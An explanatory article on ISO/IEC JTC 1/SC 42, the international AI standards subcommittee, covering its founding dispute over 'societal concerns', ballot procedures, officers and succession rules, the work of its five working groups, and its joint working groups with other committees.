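# ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: working groups and leadership of the international AI standards committee

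## What SC 42 is and who leads it

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the committee that writes international standards on artificial intelligence for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI systems it develops or uses, and auditors can certify a company against it. SC 42 first met in April 2018. Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired it from the start, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat.

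SC 42 is a subcommittee of Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. Other JTC 1 subcommittees cover subjects such as software engineering (SC 7) and information security (SC 27). Two boards sit above JTC 1 and must ratify any new subcommittee: ISO's Technical Management Board and IEC's Standardization Management Board.

### Members, working groups and the path to a standard

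The members of these committees are countries, and each takes part through its national body, the standards organisation that represents it, such as ANSI for the United States, NSAI for Ireland and SAC for China. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure. Each country has one vote in a joint committee, even where separate organisations represent it in ISO and in IEC. A national body chooses its status for each committee. A participating member (P-member) must vote and contribute to meetings, while an observing member (O-member) receives the documents and may comment and attend.

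Experts in SC 42's working groups (WGs) draft its documents. P-members appoint most of these experts, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their country. Outside organisations can take part through a liaison, which lets them receive documents and comment but not vote. SC 42 has five working groups of its own and shares several joint working groups (JWGs) with committees whose subjects overlap with AI.

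A full International Standard goes through up to seven stages.

| Stage | Text | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee registers an idea, which lapses after 24 months without a formal proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | P-members vote, normally over 12 weeks; two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five must promise experts |
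| Preparatory | Working draft | The working group writes until its experts reach consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | Members comment for eight to 16 weeks, sometimes on several successive drafts |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | All national bodies vote over six weeks, with no further technical changes |
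| Publication | International Standard | The central offices publish it within six weeks |

Every national body may vote in the enquiry and approval ballots, whether or not it is a member of SC 42. To pass either ballot, a draft needs two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A draft that passes enquiry and needs no technical changes skips the approval ballot. A project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months lapses automatically, unless the committee manager obtains a single extension of up to 12 months. Technical specifications, which suit subjects still in development, follow a shorter process that ends in an eight-week ballot.

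ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, gives an idea of how long SC 42 takes to develop a standard. According to the meeting chronology on its public page (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on the standard in October 2019. It approved a justification study, an extra step for standards of this type, in April 2020 and the project plan in October 2020. The standard came out in December 2023, four years after the advisory group began.

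ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced that the current rulebook, the 2026 edition, would take effect on 5 October and replace the previous edition and the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements. SC 42 appointed all its present officers under the older texts, and the new edition changes how it will choose its next convenors.

### The founding and the dispute over "societal concerns"

JTC 1 created SC 42 at its 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, the meeting where national bodies adopt the committee's resolutions. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), Resolution 12 established the subcommittee as a "system integration entity" for AI and named Diab as chair, and Resolution 13 moved JTC 1's existing work on big data into it. The plan also records that ISO took on the administration and Heather Benko of ANSI became committee manager.

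SC 42's scope is to develop standards for artificial intelligence, serve as the focus of JTC 1's work on the subject, and guide other ISO, IEC and JTC 1 committees that develop AI applications. That last task is unusual and explains much of the structure SC 42 has since built.

The ISO and IEC boards took up the proposal in November 2017. IEC's approval included societal concerns, but ISO's board left them out of the programme of work in its Resolution 125/2017. ISO and IEC therefore still disagreed about whether the new subcommittee could work on the effects of AI on society when it held its first plenary in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018.

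SC 42 responded with its own resolution, which asked for the exclusion to be removed on the terms set out in an attached explanatory paper. It conceded that "societal concerns" is a very broad term, with meanings both inside and outside JTC 1's remit. This suggests ISO had worried that the term's breadth might let an information technology committee claim a mandate over social policy. JTC 1 endorsed the request, ISO's board agreed in Resolution 53/2018, and IEC replied that it had nothing to change. The boards completed the ratification in May 2018.

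SC 42 divided societal concerns between its working groups for trustworthiness and use cases in October 2018, and never created a separate group for them. In April 2019 it approved a technical report on ethical and societal concerns under the trustworthiness group.

At the Beijing meeting, SC 42 set up one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups, on computational approaches, trustworthiness, and use cases. Study groups explore a field before any drafting starts. SC 42 took over the big data programme on 7 May 2018, and JTC 1 closed the group that had run it. At its second plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018, SC 42 formed working groups for big data, trustworthiness, and use cases. WG 5 replaced the computational study group in April 2019. David Filip, Fumihiro Maruyama and Tangli Liu, who had convened the three study groups, each went on to lead the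 working group that succeeded theirs.

### What the officers do

A subcommittee chair has considerable procedural power but no vote. Under the Directives, the chair runs the meetings and must set national loyalties aside, and so cannot also be a national body's delegate in the same committee. The chair's most important power is to judge consensus. After the comment stage of a committee draft, the chair decides whether the P-members agree enough for the draft to go to an enquiry ballot. Consensus here means no sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned, and it does not require unanimity. The leadership must hear sustained opposition and try to resolve it, but may go ahead if that fails, and the objector can then appeal.

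The committee manager works for the secretariat, which for SC 42 is ANSI. She circulates drafts, launches ballots, collects comments, prepares agendas and tracks each project against its target dates. She must post a meeting's decisions within 48 hours and its minutes within four weeks. She also advises the rest of the committee on procedure, which matters because most of its editors are volunteers with other jobs. The secretariat must be neutral, like the chair, and the two share responsibility for managing the committee.

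A convenor leads each working group. The parent committee appoints the convenor, and the convenor's national body or liaison organisation confirms the appointment. Convenors call and run the group's meetings and seek consensus among its experts. They can invite a guest to up to two meetings, and they report persistently inactive experts to the committee manager. They can also propose that a draft skip the committee stage, but the chair decides.

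Convenors cannot commit the subcommittee to anything. A working group can only make recommendations. It cannot start a project or widen a document's scope, and its convenor does not choose the project leaders. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) shows how this worked at the October meeting in Versailles. WG 2 wanted a standard on describing machine-learning models, and its recommendation went to the plenary, which agreed to hold an NP ballot over the objections of the United Kingdom and the United States, with seven other countries abstaining. Even changing "Quality model" to "Quality models" in the title of ISO/IEC 25059 required a resolution by the national bodies.

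The 2026 Directives divide responsibility for each document between a project leader, who manages the schedule and discussions and reports on progress, and an optional project editor, who maintains the text and follows the group's editing instructions. If there is no editor, the leader does both jobs. SC 42's resolutions up to 2024 refer only to project editors. An editor can influence a standard by proposing wording, but cannot overrule the group.

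### The officers

The table follows the business plan that JTC 1 circulated on 22 September 2025, with predecessors and terms added from SC 42's other records. Joint groups can have a second convenor from the partner committee.

| Post | Holder, September 2025 | National body | Predecessor | End of term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Wael William Diab | ANSI (United States) | None | 2027 |
| Committee manager | Heather Benko | ANSI (United States) | None | No fixed term |
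| WG 1, foundational standards | Marta Janczarski | NSAI (Ireland) | Paul Cotton, SCC (Canada) | 2027 |
| WG 2, data | David Boyd | ANSI (United States) | Wo Chang, ANSI (United States) | Not public |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | David Filip | NSAI (Ireland) | None | 2027 |
| WG 4, use cases and applications | Nobuhiro Hosokawa | JISC (Japan) | Fumihiro Maruyama, JISC (Japan) | 2027 |
| WG 5, computational approaches | Ning Sun | SAC (China) | Tangli Liu, SAC (China) | Not public |
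| JWG 2, testing | Adam Leon Smith | BSI (United Kingdom) | None | 2027 |
| JWG 2, for SC 7 | Stuart Reid | BSI (United Kingdom) | None | Not public |
| JWG 3, health informatics | Shusaku Tsumoto | JISC (Japan) | None | Not public |
| JWG 4, functional safety | Riccardo Mariani | UNI (Italy) | None | Not public |
| JWG 5, natural language processing | Lauriane Aufrant | AFNOR (France) | None | Not public |
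| JWG 5, for ISO/TC 37 | Avashlin Moodley | SABS (South Africa) | None | Not public |
| JWG 6, conformity assessment | Martina Paul | SNV (Switzerland) | None | Not public |
| JWG 6, for ISO CASCO | Graeme Drake | SA (Australia) | None | Not public |
| JWG 7, financial systems | Aditya Mohan | NSAI (Ireland) | None | Not public |
| JWG 7, for ISO/TC 68 | Jim Northey | ANSI (United States) | None | Not public |

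Two working groups also have secretaries, Aditya Mohan in WG 3 and Yuchang Cheng of Japan in WG 4. JWG 1, on the governance of AI, is missing from the table because SC 42 disbanded it in April 2022, when its only standard was complete.

The sources for these names contain errors. JTC 1's public page for SC 42 dates from November 2024 and still lists Cotton and Maruyama as convenors, though both stepped down at the end of that year. The business plan lists Graeme Drake under ISO/TC 37, the committee on language and terminology, but Drake represents CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The 2024 page names the right committee for Drake but the wrong group, JWG 5. The inner pages of the business plan are dated September 2024, a date evidently left over from the previous edition, since the text covers standards published in September 2025.

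There seems to be no newer public list of convenors, so the table may not include changes made during 2026. ISO's committee page still listed Diab as chair in June 2026, with a term to the end of 2027.

### Terms and succession

The Directives let a subcommittee chair serve up to six years, with extensions of up to three years, for a maximum of nine. In May 2024 ISO listed Diab's term as ending in December 2024, so he has since received three more years, to December 2027. By then he will have served nine years and eight months, counted from the Beijing meeting. His tenure comes to exactly nine years only if counted from January 2019. On either count, a further term would need an exception from the chief executives of ISO and IEC or from their technical boards.

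ANSI, as secretariat, nominates the next chair, and JTC 1 approves the nominee by a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. The central office asks the secretariat about the next chair 12 months before a term ends, which for SC 42 is about now, at the end of 2026. If ANSI has no candidate, it can open a 12-week call for nominations. The Directives encourage secretariats to consider someone from another country, but ANSI may nominate a second American.

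It could also name a chair-elect, who spends up to a year learning the job beside the incumbent. JTC 1 now does this regularly. At its São Paulo plenary in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) appointed chairs-elect for two subcommittees, Anupam Agrawal for SC 7 and Makoto Murata for SC 34. Both will take over in 2027. The Technical Management Board also appointed Laura Lindsay, ANSI's nominee, as JTC 1's own chair-elect for 2026 and chair for 2027–2029, according to a bilingual edition of *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* from Japan's national body and the Japanese Standards Association (JISC/JSA, 2026).

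Convenors serve terms of up to three years, and SC 42 can reappoint them any number of times. At Versailles it appointed Janczarski, Filip, Hosokawa and Smith for 2025–2027. Their terms end when Diab's does, so SC 42 will have to fill or renew the chair and at least four convenorships for January 2028. Sun took over WG 5 in April 2022 and was still in post in September 2025, so SC 42 has presumably renewed that appointment at least once.

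Renewing a convenor's term will be less of a formality than before. Under the 2026 Directives, the committee manager must hold an open call of at least six weeks before the term expires, even if the incumbent wants to stay. A contested post can go to a further six-week ballot, which the candidate with the most votes wins. An acting convenor can fill an unexpected vacancy for at most six months. In a briefing on the new edition, JISC/JSA (2026) present the compulsory call as one of the changes that committees need to know about. In 2026, before the new rules took effect, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2 (2026), the subcommittee on character sets, noted an endorsement from the United States and reappointed its WG 2 convenor for 2027–2029 in a single sentence.

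Every subcommittee must now send a succession report to the JTC 1 plenary each November, separate from its business plan, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Plenary 2025, Singapore* (2025). SC 2 circulated its draft to national bodies for comment in the summer of 2026. The requirement gave SC 42 two reports, in 2025 and 2026, in which to deal with the cluster of terms ending in 2027.

### Where the officers come from

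Serving as secretary has been a good route to becoming a convenor. Three of the nine people in SC 42's published lists of secretaries, past and present, have led a group. The five working groups have changed convenor four times, and twice the group's own secretary took over. Hosokawa was secretary of the use cases study group and then of WG 4 before succeeding Maruyama, and Sun was secretary of WG 5 before succeeding Liu. Mohan became convenor of the new JWG 7 while staying on as secretary of WG 3.

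Three of the four handovers also kept the post in the same country: the United States for WG 2, Japan for WG 4, and China for WG 5. The WG 1 post moved from Canada to Ireland. Four cases are a small sample, but the pattern is easy to explain, because a secretary usually comes from the convenor's national body, knows the group's work, and already has an employer willing to pay for the time.

Including the two secretaries, the September 2025 list has 19 posts, held by people from ten countries. The United States and Ireland have four each, though Mohan holds two of the Irish ones. Japan has three, the United Kingdom two, and Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland one each. This is a narrow group for a subcommittee that has 49 P-members and where about a third of the member countries are developing ones. South Africa's post, which ISO/TC 37 filled, is the only one in Africa,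 and Latin America has none. The United States has more weight than its four posts suggest, because ANSI also runs JTC 1's secretariat and nominated JTC 1's next chair.

Editorships are more widely spread. At Versailles, SC 42 renewed 27 of them, held by people from 12 countries: four each for Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, three for South Korea, two each for Canada, China, India and the United States, and one each for Australia, Austria, France and Sweden. Germany, South Korea and India have nine of these editorships between them but hold no office in the 2025 table. Ireland holds four offices but none of the 27 editorships.

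China has one convenor and two of the 27 renewed editorships on SC 42's lists, a share that looks small beside what its government reports. In People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), Sun Wei, an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation, says China has led 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors. The two counts probably measure different things, since sector standards mostly belong to other committees and "led" may well include proposing a project that someone else then edits.

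## The five working groups and what each produces

SC 42 divides its work by subject among five working groups. The groups write International Standards, technical specifications (TS) and technical reports (TR). A technical report surveys a subject and sets no requirements.

### WG 1: foundational standards

WG 1 dates from SC 42's first plenary in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshops*, a web page on the committee's first structure, says the group was formed because AI involves researchers, companies, policymakers and ethics advocates, who need a common vocabulary to work together.

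Two standards from 2022 supply that vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms and concepts, and ISO/IEC 23053 gives a framework for describing systems that use machine learning. WG 1 had five definitions of "artificial intelligence" until spring 2019, when it replaced them with a single new one, according to the meeting history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

WG 1 also wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and two standards that go with it. ISO/IEC 42005 (May 2025) gives guidance on impact assessment, in which an organisation identifies and documents how an AI system and its foreseeable uses affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42006 (July 2025) sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies against 42001, in addition to the general rules for certifying management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

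ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record two steps toward more support for 42001, the start of preliminary work on guidelines for auditing an AI management system and a proposal for a 42001 handbook for small and medium-sized companies. At the same meeting, in Seoul, SC 42 gave WG 1 more time to amend 22989 and 23053, moving both amendments to a 36-month timetable with publication due on 26 October 2026.

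### WG 2: data

SC 42 formed WG 2 in October 2018 under the name "Big Data", and the group worked almost entirely on that subject for 18 months. It inherited its first projects from WG 9, the JTC 1 group on big data. These were an overview and vocabulary (ISO/IEC 20546) and a reference architecture (the 20547 series), which describes the parts of a big data system and how they fit together. An Indian proposal from those 18 months, on managing the process of data analytics, became ISO/IEC 24668 in 2022.

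In April 2020 SC 42 renamed WG 2 "Data" and extended its remit to all data related to AI, big data and analytics. At the same meeting SC 42 agreed to ballot three parts of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, which became the group's main work. A few months earlier, it had asked the group to study how to extend an existing data quality model, ISO/IEC 25012, to AI. Part 2 of the series (November 2024) builds on that model. It defines measurable characteristics of data quality and applies to text, images and audio as well as databases. Part 5 (February 2025) sets out how boards and senior managers should direct and monitor data quality across an organisation.

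WG 2's newer projects have met more resistance. At Versailles in October 2024, the United States objected to a ballot on removing identifying information from training data, and France objected to a technical report on data profiles, which describe the data a model needs and uses. Both went ahead. WG 2 has also done preliminary work on using generated data for analytics and machine learning.

### WG 3: trustworthiness

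The brief of the study group that preceded WG 3 covered robustness, resilience, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. When SC 42 turned the group into a working group in October 2018, the committee approved three technical reports: an overview of trustworthiness (TR 24028, 2020), a survey of bias (TR 24027, 2021) and an overview of how to assess the robustness of neural networks (TR 24029-1, 2021).

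Several later documents build on these surveys by describing methods. TS 12791 (October 2024) describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias in systems that sort things into categories or predict numerical values. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to assess a neural network's robustness using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving how the network will behave. WG 3 also wrote ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), the guidance on AI risk management, and TS 6254 (September 2025), on ways to explain how a model reaches its outputs.

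Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, lists nine further drafts and six preliminary items. Four of the drafts give a fair idea of the range:

- ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance on human oversight, meaning human control and monitoring of AI systems. It extends TS 8200, WG 3's earlier specification on controllability, and was due in March 2026.
- The second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 adds a quality model for AI services. Its target was September 2026.
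- ISO/IEC 25029 covers AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. It began in the European AI standards committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. SC 42 first allowed it 18 months, then 36, and now expects to publish it in April 2027.
- Part 3 of the robustness series, on statistical methods, has too few contributors. WG 3 had to cancel two of its meetings in 2024 because nobody had submitted anything.

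Filip's report also shows how WG 3 filters its own ideas before a plenary. The group went to Versailles with five possible new proposals and put forward two, on assessing reliability and on a template for documenting ethical implications. It held back the other three, including one on watermarking, for more work.

### Why risk management is not in WG 1

The guidance on AI risk, 23894, and the management system standard, 42001, come from different working groups, even though a company that manages its AI under 42001 has to manage the risks. This is mostly because work on 23894 started earlier. Germany's proposal on risk assessment reached SC 42 in October 2018, and the trustworthiness study group took it forward. When SC 42 set up its advisory group on a management system standard a year later, 23894 already had an editor. SC 42 assigned 42001 to WG 1 only in October 2020.

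The standards also differ in subject. 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, whatever AI it uses, which suits the group whose documents all the other groups rely on. IEC described 42005 and 42006 in its news coverage as standards that support 42001, so it made sense to keep the three standards together. Bias and robustness are properties of a particular system, and human oversight concerns how people control one.

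Risk management doesn't fit this scheme well, because 23894 is also mainly about what an organisation should do. The two groups have shared at least one editor, Peter Deussen of Germany, who worked on 23894 in WG 3 and 42005 in WG 1.

### Two WG 3 documents, stage by stage

TS 12791 covers bias, and ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that makes an AI system transparent. The two projects started together. SC 42 agreed to ballot both in October 2021, and they won approval a day apart. The table gives the planned dates from Filip's report up to the first formal ballot, then what happened next.

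| Step | TS 12791, bias | ISO/IEC 12792, transparency |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 agrees to hold a proposal ballot | October 2021 | October 2021 |
| Project approved | 14 February 2022 | 15 February 2022 |
| Committee draft | 31 December 2022 | 15 February 2023 |
| First formal ballot | 22 August 2023 | 30 December 2023 |
| Next ballot | Second ballot passed by October 2024 | Due July 2024, still to come in October 2024 |
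| Publication | October 2024, two months ahead of a revised target | Due 14 February 2025, not out by September 2025 |

Most of the delay to the bias document came from a second ballot. SC 42 moved the document to a 36-month timetable so that it could repeat the vote jointly with the European committee. The second draft came out 14 months after the planned date of the first ballot and passed by 28 votes to one, with 11 abstentions. The joint vote may have made a separate European standard on the same subject unnecessary.

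Filip reports that administrative problems with the committee draft delayed the transparency standard by about two months. The project then had to leave ISO's online drafting system, which could not handle parallel ballots with the European standards body. WG 3 was still working through comments on the enquiry draft at Versailles, three months after the final draft should have been ready. The standard is not among the publications listed in SC 42's 2025 business plan, so it ran at least seven months late.

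TS 6254, on explainability, took longer than either. SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal in October 2020. The experts reached strong consensus on the committee draft, but writing the agreed changes into the text was complicated. A year after SC 42 granted a nine-month extension, the draft had not gone to its final ballot. TS 6254 came out in September 2025, about 20 months after its target date. In all three projects, coordination and editing seem to have taken more time than disagreement between countries.

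### WG 4: use cases and applications

WG 4 grew out of the study group on use cases, which are short, structured descriptions of how someone applies AI to a task. SC 42 uses them to work with committees for particular industries, which contribute examples from their own fields. SC 42's experts then draw technical requirements from these examples. The main collection, TR 24030, had more than 130 use cases in its 2021 edition and more than 185 in its second edition, published in 2024. Industry and infrastructure account for the most, followed by health.

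The group also wrote ISO/IEC 5338, on AI system life cycle processes, and ISO/IEC 5339, guidance for AI applications. In 2025 SC 42 published two technical reports in the same area. TR 20226 surveys the environmental effects of AI systems, such as carbon emissions and waste, and possible ways to measure them, but it does not cover how AI might help the environment. TR 21221 describes the benefits of AI systems as the people affected perceive them.

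Most of WG 4's recent proposals concern human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems work on a task together. SC 42 registered a technical report of use cases (TR 42109) in April 2024, under an editor from Uganda, and later postponed its target date by a year to April 2026. At Versailles, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a framework standard. The ballot on a third proposal, on how organisations should put human-machine teaming into practice (25880), ended on 21 April 2026, according to ISO's (2026) list of new work items.

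### WG 5: computational approaches

WG 5, which dates from April 2019, covers the methods by which AI systems compute and how to measure their performance.

TR 24372 surveys the main computational approaches. ISO/IEC 5392 (2024) gives a reference architecture for knowledge engineering, the practice of building explicit facts and rules into a system. TR 17903 is an overview of hardware for machine learning. ISO/IEC 4213 specifies how to measure the performance of classification models, and WG 5 is extending it to regression, clustering and recommendation.

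Several current projects concern efficiency. TS 42112 covers training, TS 25258 covers inference (running a trained model), and TS 42111 covers lightweight systems for devices with limited resources. TS 42111 needed a second proposal ballot, which the United States opposed. At Versailles, SC 42 then excluded training efficiency from the scope of TS 42111, presumably to avoid overlap with TS 42112.

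### Plans for the next five years

Each group revises its roadmap every year. The business plan of September 2025 gives these examples:

| Group | One year | Three years | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Map the documents that support management systems, risk, governance and terminology | Consider revising existing standards; monitor terminology | Consider further revisions |
| WG 2 | Data and context management for AI agents | Data provenance | Data that quantum computers store or process |
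| WG 4 | Continue work on human-machine teaming and use cases; propose new projects on teaming | Human-machine teaming and AI agents | New topics drawn from use cases |
| WG 5 | Continue projects on performance, efficiency and knowledge enhancement | A series on adding knowledge to pretrained models | Possibly artificial general intelligence |

The plan has no roadmap for WG 3, but Filip's report describes how the group chooses its projects. WG 3 keeps a matrix of trustworthiness characteristics and marks which ones its standards cover. To find gaps, the group compares the matrix with the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Singapore's framework. In October 2024, the main gaps were safety in general and the robustness of systems other than neural networks.

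Filip also wants more standards with verifiable requirements, so that regulators can use them. Seven of the ten WG 3 publications he lists don't set such requirements, since five are technical reports and two are guidance.

These plans are slow compared with the pace of AI development. WG 4's three-year horizon for work on AI agents runs to 2028, but companies are already building agents. WG 5 places artificial general intelligence at least five years away, but some forecasters expect it sooner.

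### Where the division breaks down

SC 42 assigns each project to a group by resolution, but some subjects do not fit in one group. In October 2019 it assigned four study topics on the engineering of AI systems. It gave data quality to WG 2, verification and validation to WG 3, and life cycles to WG 4. It gave the fourth topic, how to write requirements and acceptance criteria for an AI system, to WG 3 and WG 4 jointly.

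Filip singles out an overlap between those same two groups, with human oversight in WG 3 and human-machine teaming in WG 4. A doctor who reviews an AI system's diagnoses and can overrule them is both overseeing the system and working in a team with it. Both groups therefore have to describe when a person should step in and who is responsible for the result, and they could easily give different answers.

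The two subjects have moved closer together since that report. At Versailles, WG 3 held back a proposal on the governance and management of human oversight. WG 4's 2026 proposal on the organisational side of human-machine teaming seems to cover many of the same topics.

Terminology causes similar trouble. Filip lists terms that need coordination across projects and groups, including explainability, interpretability, transparency, automation, life cycle, and verification and validation. For example, WG 1 describes the AI life cycle in 22989, WG 4 sets out its processes in 5338, and ISO/IEC 8183 has a separate life cycle for data. WG 2 has a quality model for data, and WG 3 has quality models for AI systems. A company that uses several of these standards has to check whether a word means the same thing in each.

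At Versailles, SC 42 acted on the advice of a short-term group it had set up on terminology. The resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 required WG 1 to study the group's material and report back for the April 2025 plenary, and to plan an expert review of 22989 starting 18 months before ISO's periodic review in 2027. SC 42 also asked its committee manager to consider terminology training for editors, and to propose that ISO's drafting system bring together all the terms a standard imports from elsewhere.

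This remedy is sensible but weak, because WG 1 can recommend a definition to the other groups but cannot impose it. The vocabulary also keeps growing outside WG 1, where a joint group is drafting a healthcare part of 22989. SC 42 is also writing a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities (ISO/IEC 42102), now due in April 2027 after an extension that the United Kingdom opposed. The September 2025 business plan still lists terminology among WG 1's tasks for the next year and the next three years.

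### Generative AI, agents and incident reporting

Generative AI is now part of the work of all five groups. WG 1's amendments add it to the basic vocabulary. WG 5's work on adding knowledge to pretrained models is closely related. The new projects in the business plan include guidance for generative AI applications.

WG 4 proposed a standard on the quality of data that generative systems produce, and SC 42 placed it in WG 2. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the ballot, but the project went ahead. WG 3's planning group proposed work on managing the risks of generative AI, and national bodies backed the proposal by 23 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. It appears to have become TS 25568, which was still in development in summer 2026. Singapore has since proposed a standard on testing generative AI (In Diplomacy, 2026), a subject that one of the joint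 groups handles.

As of summer 2026, SC 42 had no project specifically on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. USNC Current's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of the US National Committee's newsletter, reports that SC 42 was discussing agents in its plenaries and working groups and extending existing standards to cover them, above all 22989 and 23053. Extending these standards keeps the vocabulary consistent, but the newsletter also identifies gaps that new definitions will not fill. It is unclear how 42001 applies when a certified company uses agents, or who is accountable when several agents share a decision. There are also no agreed reference architectures or performance measures for agents, and developing them would be natural work for WG 5.

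The Internet Engineering Task Force, the World Wide Web Consortium and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation have moved faster than SC 42 on the technical side, and are working on ways for agents to communicate with each other or with websites. Some of these protocols may be well established before SC 42 has a project on agents.

SC 42 added AI incident reporting to its work programme in the year to September 2025. The business plan lists it as a new area but does not assign it to a group. A related standard already in development, ISO/IEC 24970, covers how AI systems should log events. Investigators would need those logs to reconstruct an incident.

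## Joint working groups with other committees

SC 42 also has to work with the committees that know the industries and technologies in which people use AI. It does this mostly through liaisons. A committee must accept a liaison request from another committee in the same organisation, so these links are easy to set up. In June 2026, ISO listed 74 committees with access to SC 42's documents, including those for railways, lifts and microscopes. SC 42 had access to the documents of 54 committees.

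A liaison is enough when one committee is clearly responsible for a subject. SC 27 writes the standards on information security, for example, so WG 3 follows SC 27's projects on AI security and privacy. SC 42 calls this an "enhanced liaison" and has supported it with an ad hoc group, set up in October 2019 and renewed several times.

Outside organisations can do more through a liaison than other committees can. Category A organisations may propose new standards and nominate experts, who can lead projects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed a project that is now in SC 42's work programme, and one of its experts was nominated to edit a healthcare vocabulary. Category C organisations, such as the European Parliament, join a single working group and cannot lead its projects.

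A joint working group (JWG) works better than a liaison when a project needs two kinds of expertise throughout. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a representative from another committee in a working group may only present that committee's views on matters within its competence. In a JWG, experts from both committees write the text together, and both committees must agree to it.

### How two committees share a group

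Both committees must approve a joint working group (JWG) and agree on who will administer it, who may join, and whether it will start with one convenor or two. Either committee can add a co-convenor later. Co-convenors organise the work together and seek consensus among all the experts. In September 2025, JWGs 2, 5, 6 and 7 had a convenor from each committee, while SC 42's business plan named only the SC 42 convenor for JWGs 3 and 4. The 2026 Directives do not allow committees to create a JWG for a preliminary work item, so they need a formal project first.

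The administering committee registers each project, prepares the drafts, collects comments and votes, and maintains the standard after publication. The partner committee circulates the committee draft to its own members. The draft can advance only when both committees reach consensus, and both must approve any change of scope.

ISO administers SC 42, so a project shared with another ISO committee needs only one ballot at each stage. A project shared with an IEC committee needs two, one in each organisation. Each national body must consult its experts on both subjects and take a single position. If a draft fails one of the two ballots and the committees cannot agree on what to do, each decides for itself whether to continue.

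### JWG 1, from start to finish

JWG 1 grew out of a proposed standard on the governance of AI. In 2018, both SC 42 and SC 40, the JTC 1 subcommittee on IT service management and governance, had a claim to it. That October, SC 42 agreed to a joint project and to the editor SC 40 had suggested, on condition that SC 42 administered the group. JTC 1 confirmed the arrangement in November, and the group first met in person in Dublin in April 2019.

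JWG 1's only standard, ISO/IEC 38507, advises boards on how to direct and oversee their organisation's use of AI. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/JWG 1*, the guidance is also for executives, public authorities and auditors, among others. SC 42 had planned to publish the standard on 22 November 2021. It was out by April 2022, when SC 42 disbanded the group. Under the current rules, the central office disbands a group six months after its last project unless the committee manager can justify keeping it.

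When WG 3 began to consider the governance of human oversight, it wanted to build on ISO/IEC 38507. In 2024, Filip asked whether this called for an enhanced liaison with SC 40 or another joint group.

### The six active groups

SC 42 now has more active joint groups than working groups of its own. The table gives the latest public status of their main projects.

| Group | Project | Subject | Status |
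|---|---|---|---|
| JWG 2 | TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | In development, September 2025 |
| JWG 2 | TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Due July 2026 |
| JWG 3 | TR 18988 | Uses of AI in health informatics | Due April 2026 |
| JWG 3 | 22989-2 | AI terms for healthcare | In the work programme, September 2025 |
| JWG 4 | TS 22440, three parts | Functional safety | Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed April 2026 |
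| JWG 4 | TS 25223 | Measuring uncertainty in AI systems | Committee draft still to come, September 2025 |
| JWG 5 | TR 23281 | Language processing tasks | Final ballot planned by September 2026 |
| JWG 5 | 23282 | Evaluating language processing | Enquiry ballot planned by September 2026 |
| JWG 6 | 42007 | Framework for assessment schemes | In development, September 2025 |
| JWG 6 | 26582 | Assessing functional correctness | Proposal ballot closed April 2026 |
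| JWG 6 | 26741 | Describing AI systems for assessment | Proposal ballot due to close July 2026 |
| JWG 7 | Number not public | Needs of the financial industry | In the work programme, September 2025 |

### Testing, with SC 7

SC 7 is responsible for the 29119 series, the general standards on software testing. A conventional test compares a program's output with the result its specification requires. This is difficult with machine learning, because nobody has specified the right answer for every input, and even a good model is sometimes wrong. A joint working group could combine SC 7's expertise in designing and documenting tests with SC 42's knowledge of how AI systems fail.

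WG 3 had drawn up a proposal on testing AI, and in spring 2021 SC 42 suggested working on it with SC 7. JTC 1 approved an agreement under which JWG 2 would write the document, TS 29119-11, and SC 7 would maintain it after publication.

The two committees still came into conflict. By April 2024, SC 7 had proposed another standard, 29119-16, on testing machine learning systems. In its Seoul resolutions, SC 42 objected that the proposal overlapped significantly with 29119-11. It preferred that SC 7 drop the project and contribute anything missing to the existing document. If the project went ahead, SC 42 wanted JWG 2 to write the standard and would support SC 7 maintaining it afterwards.

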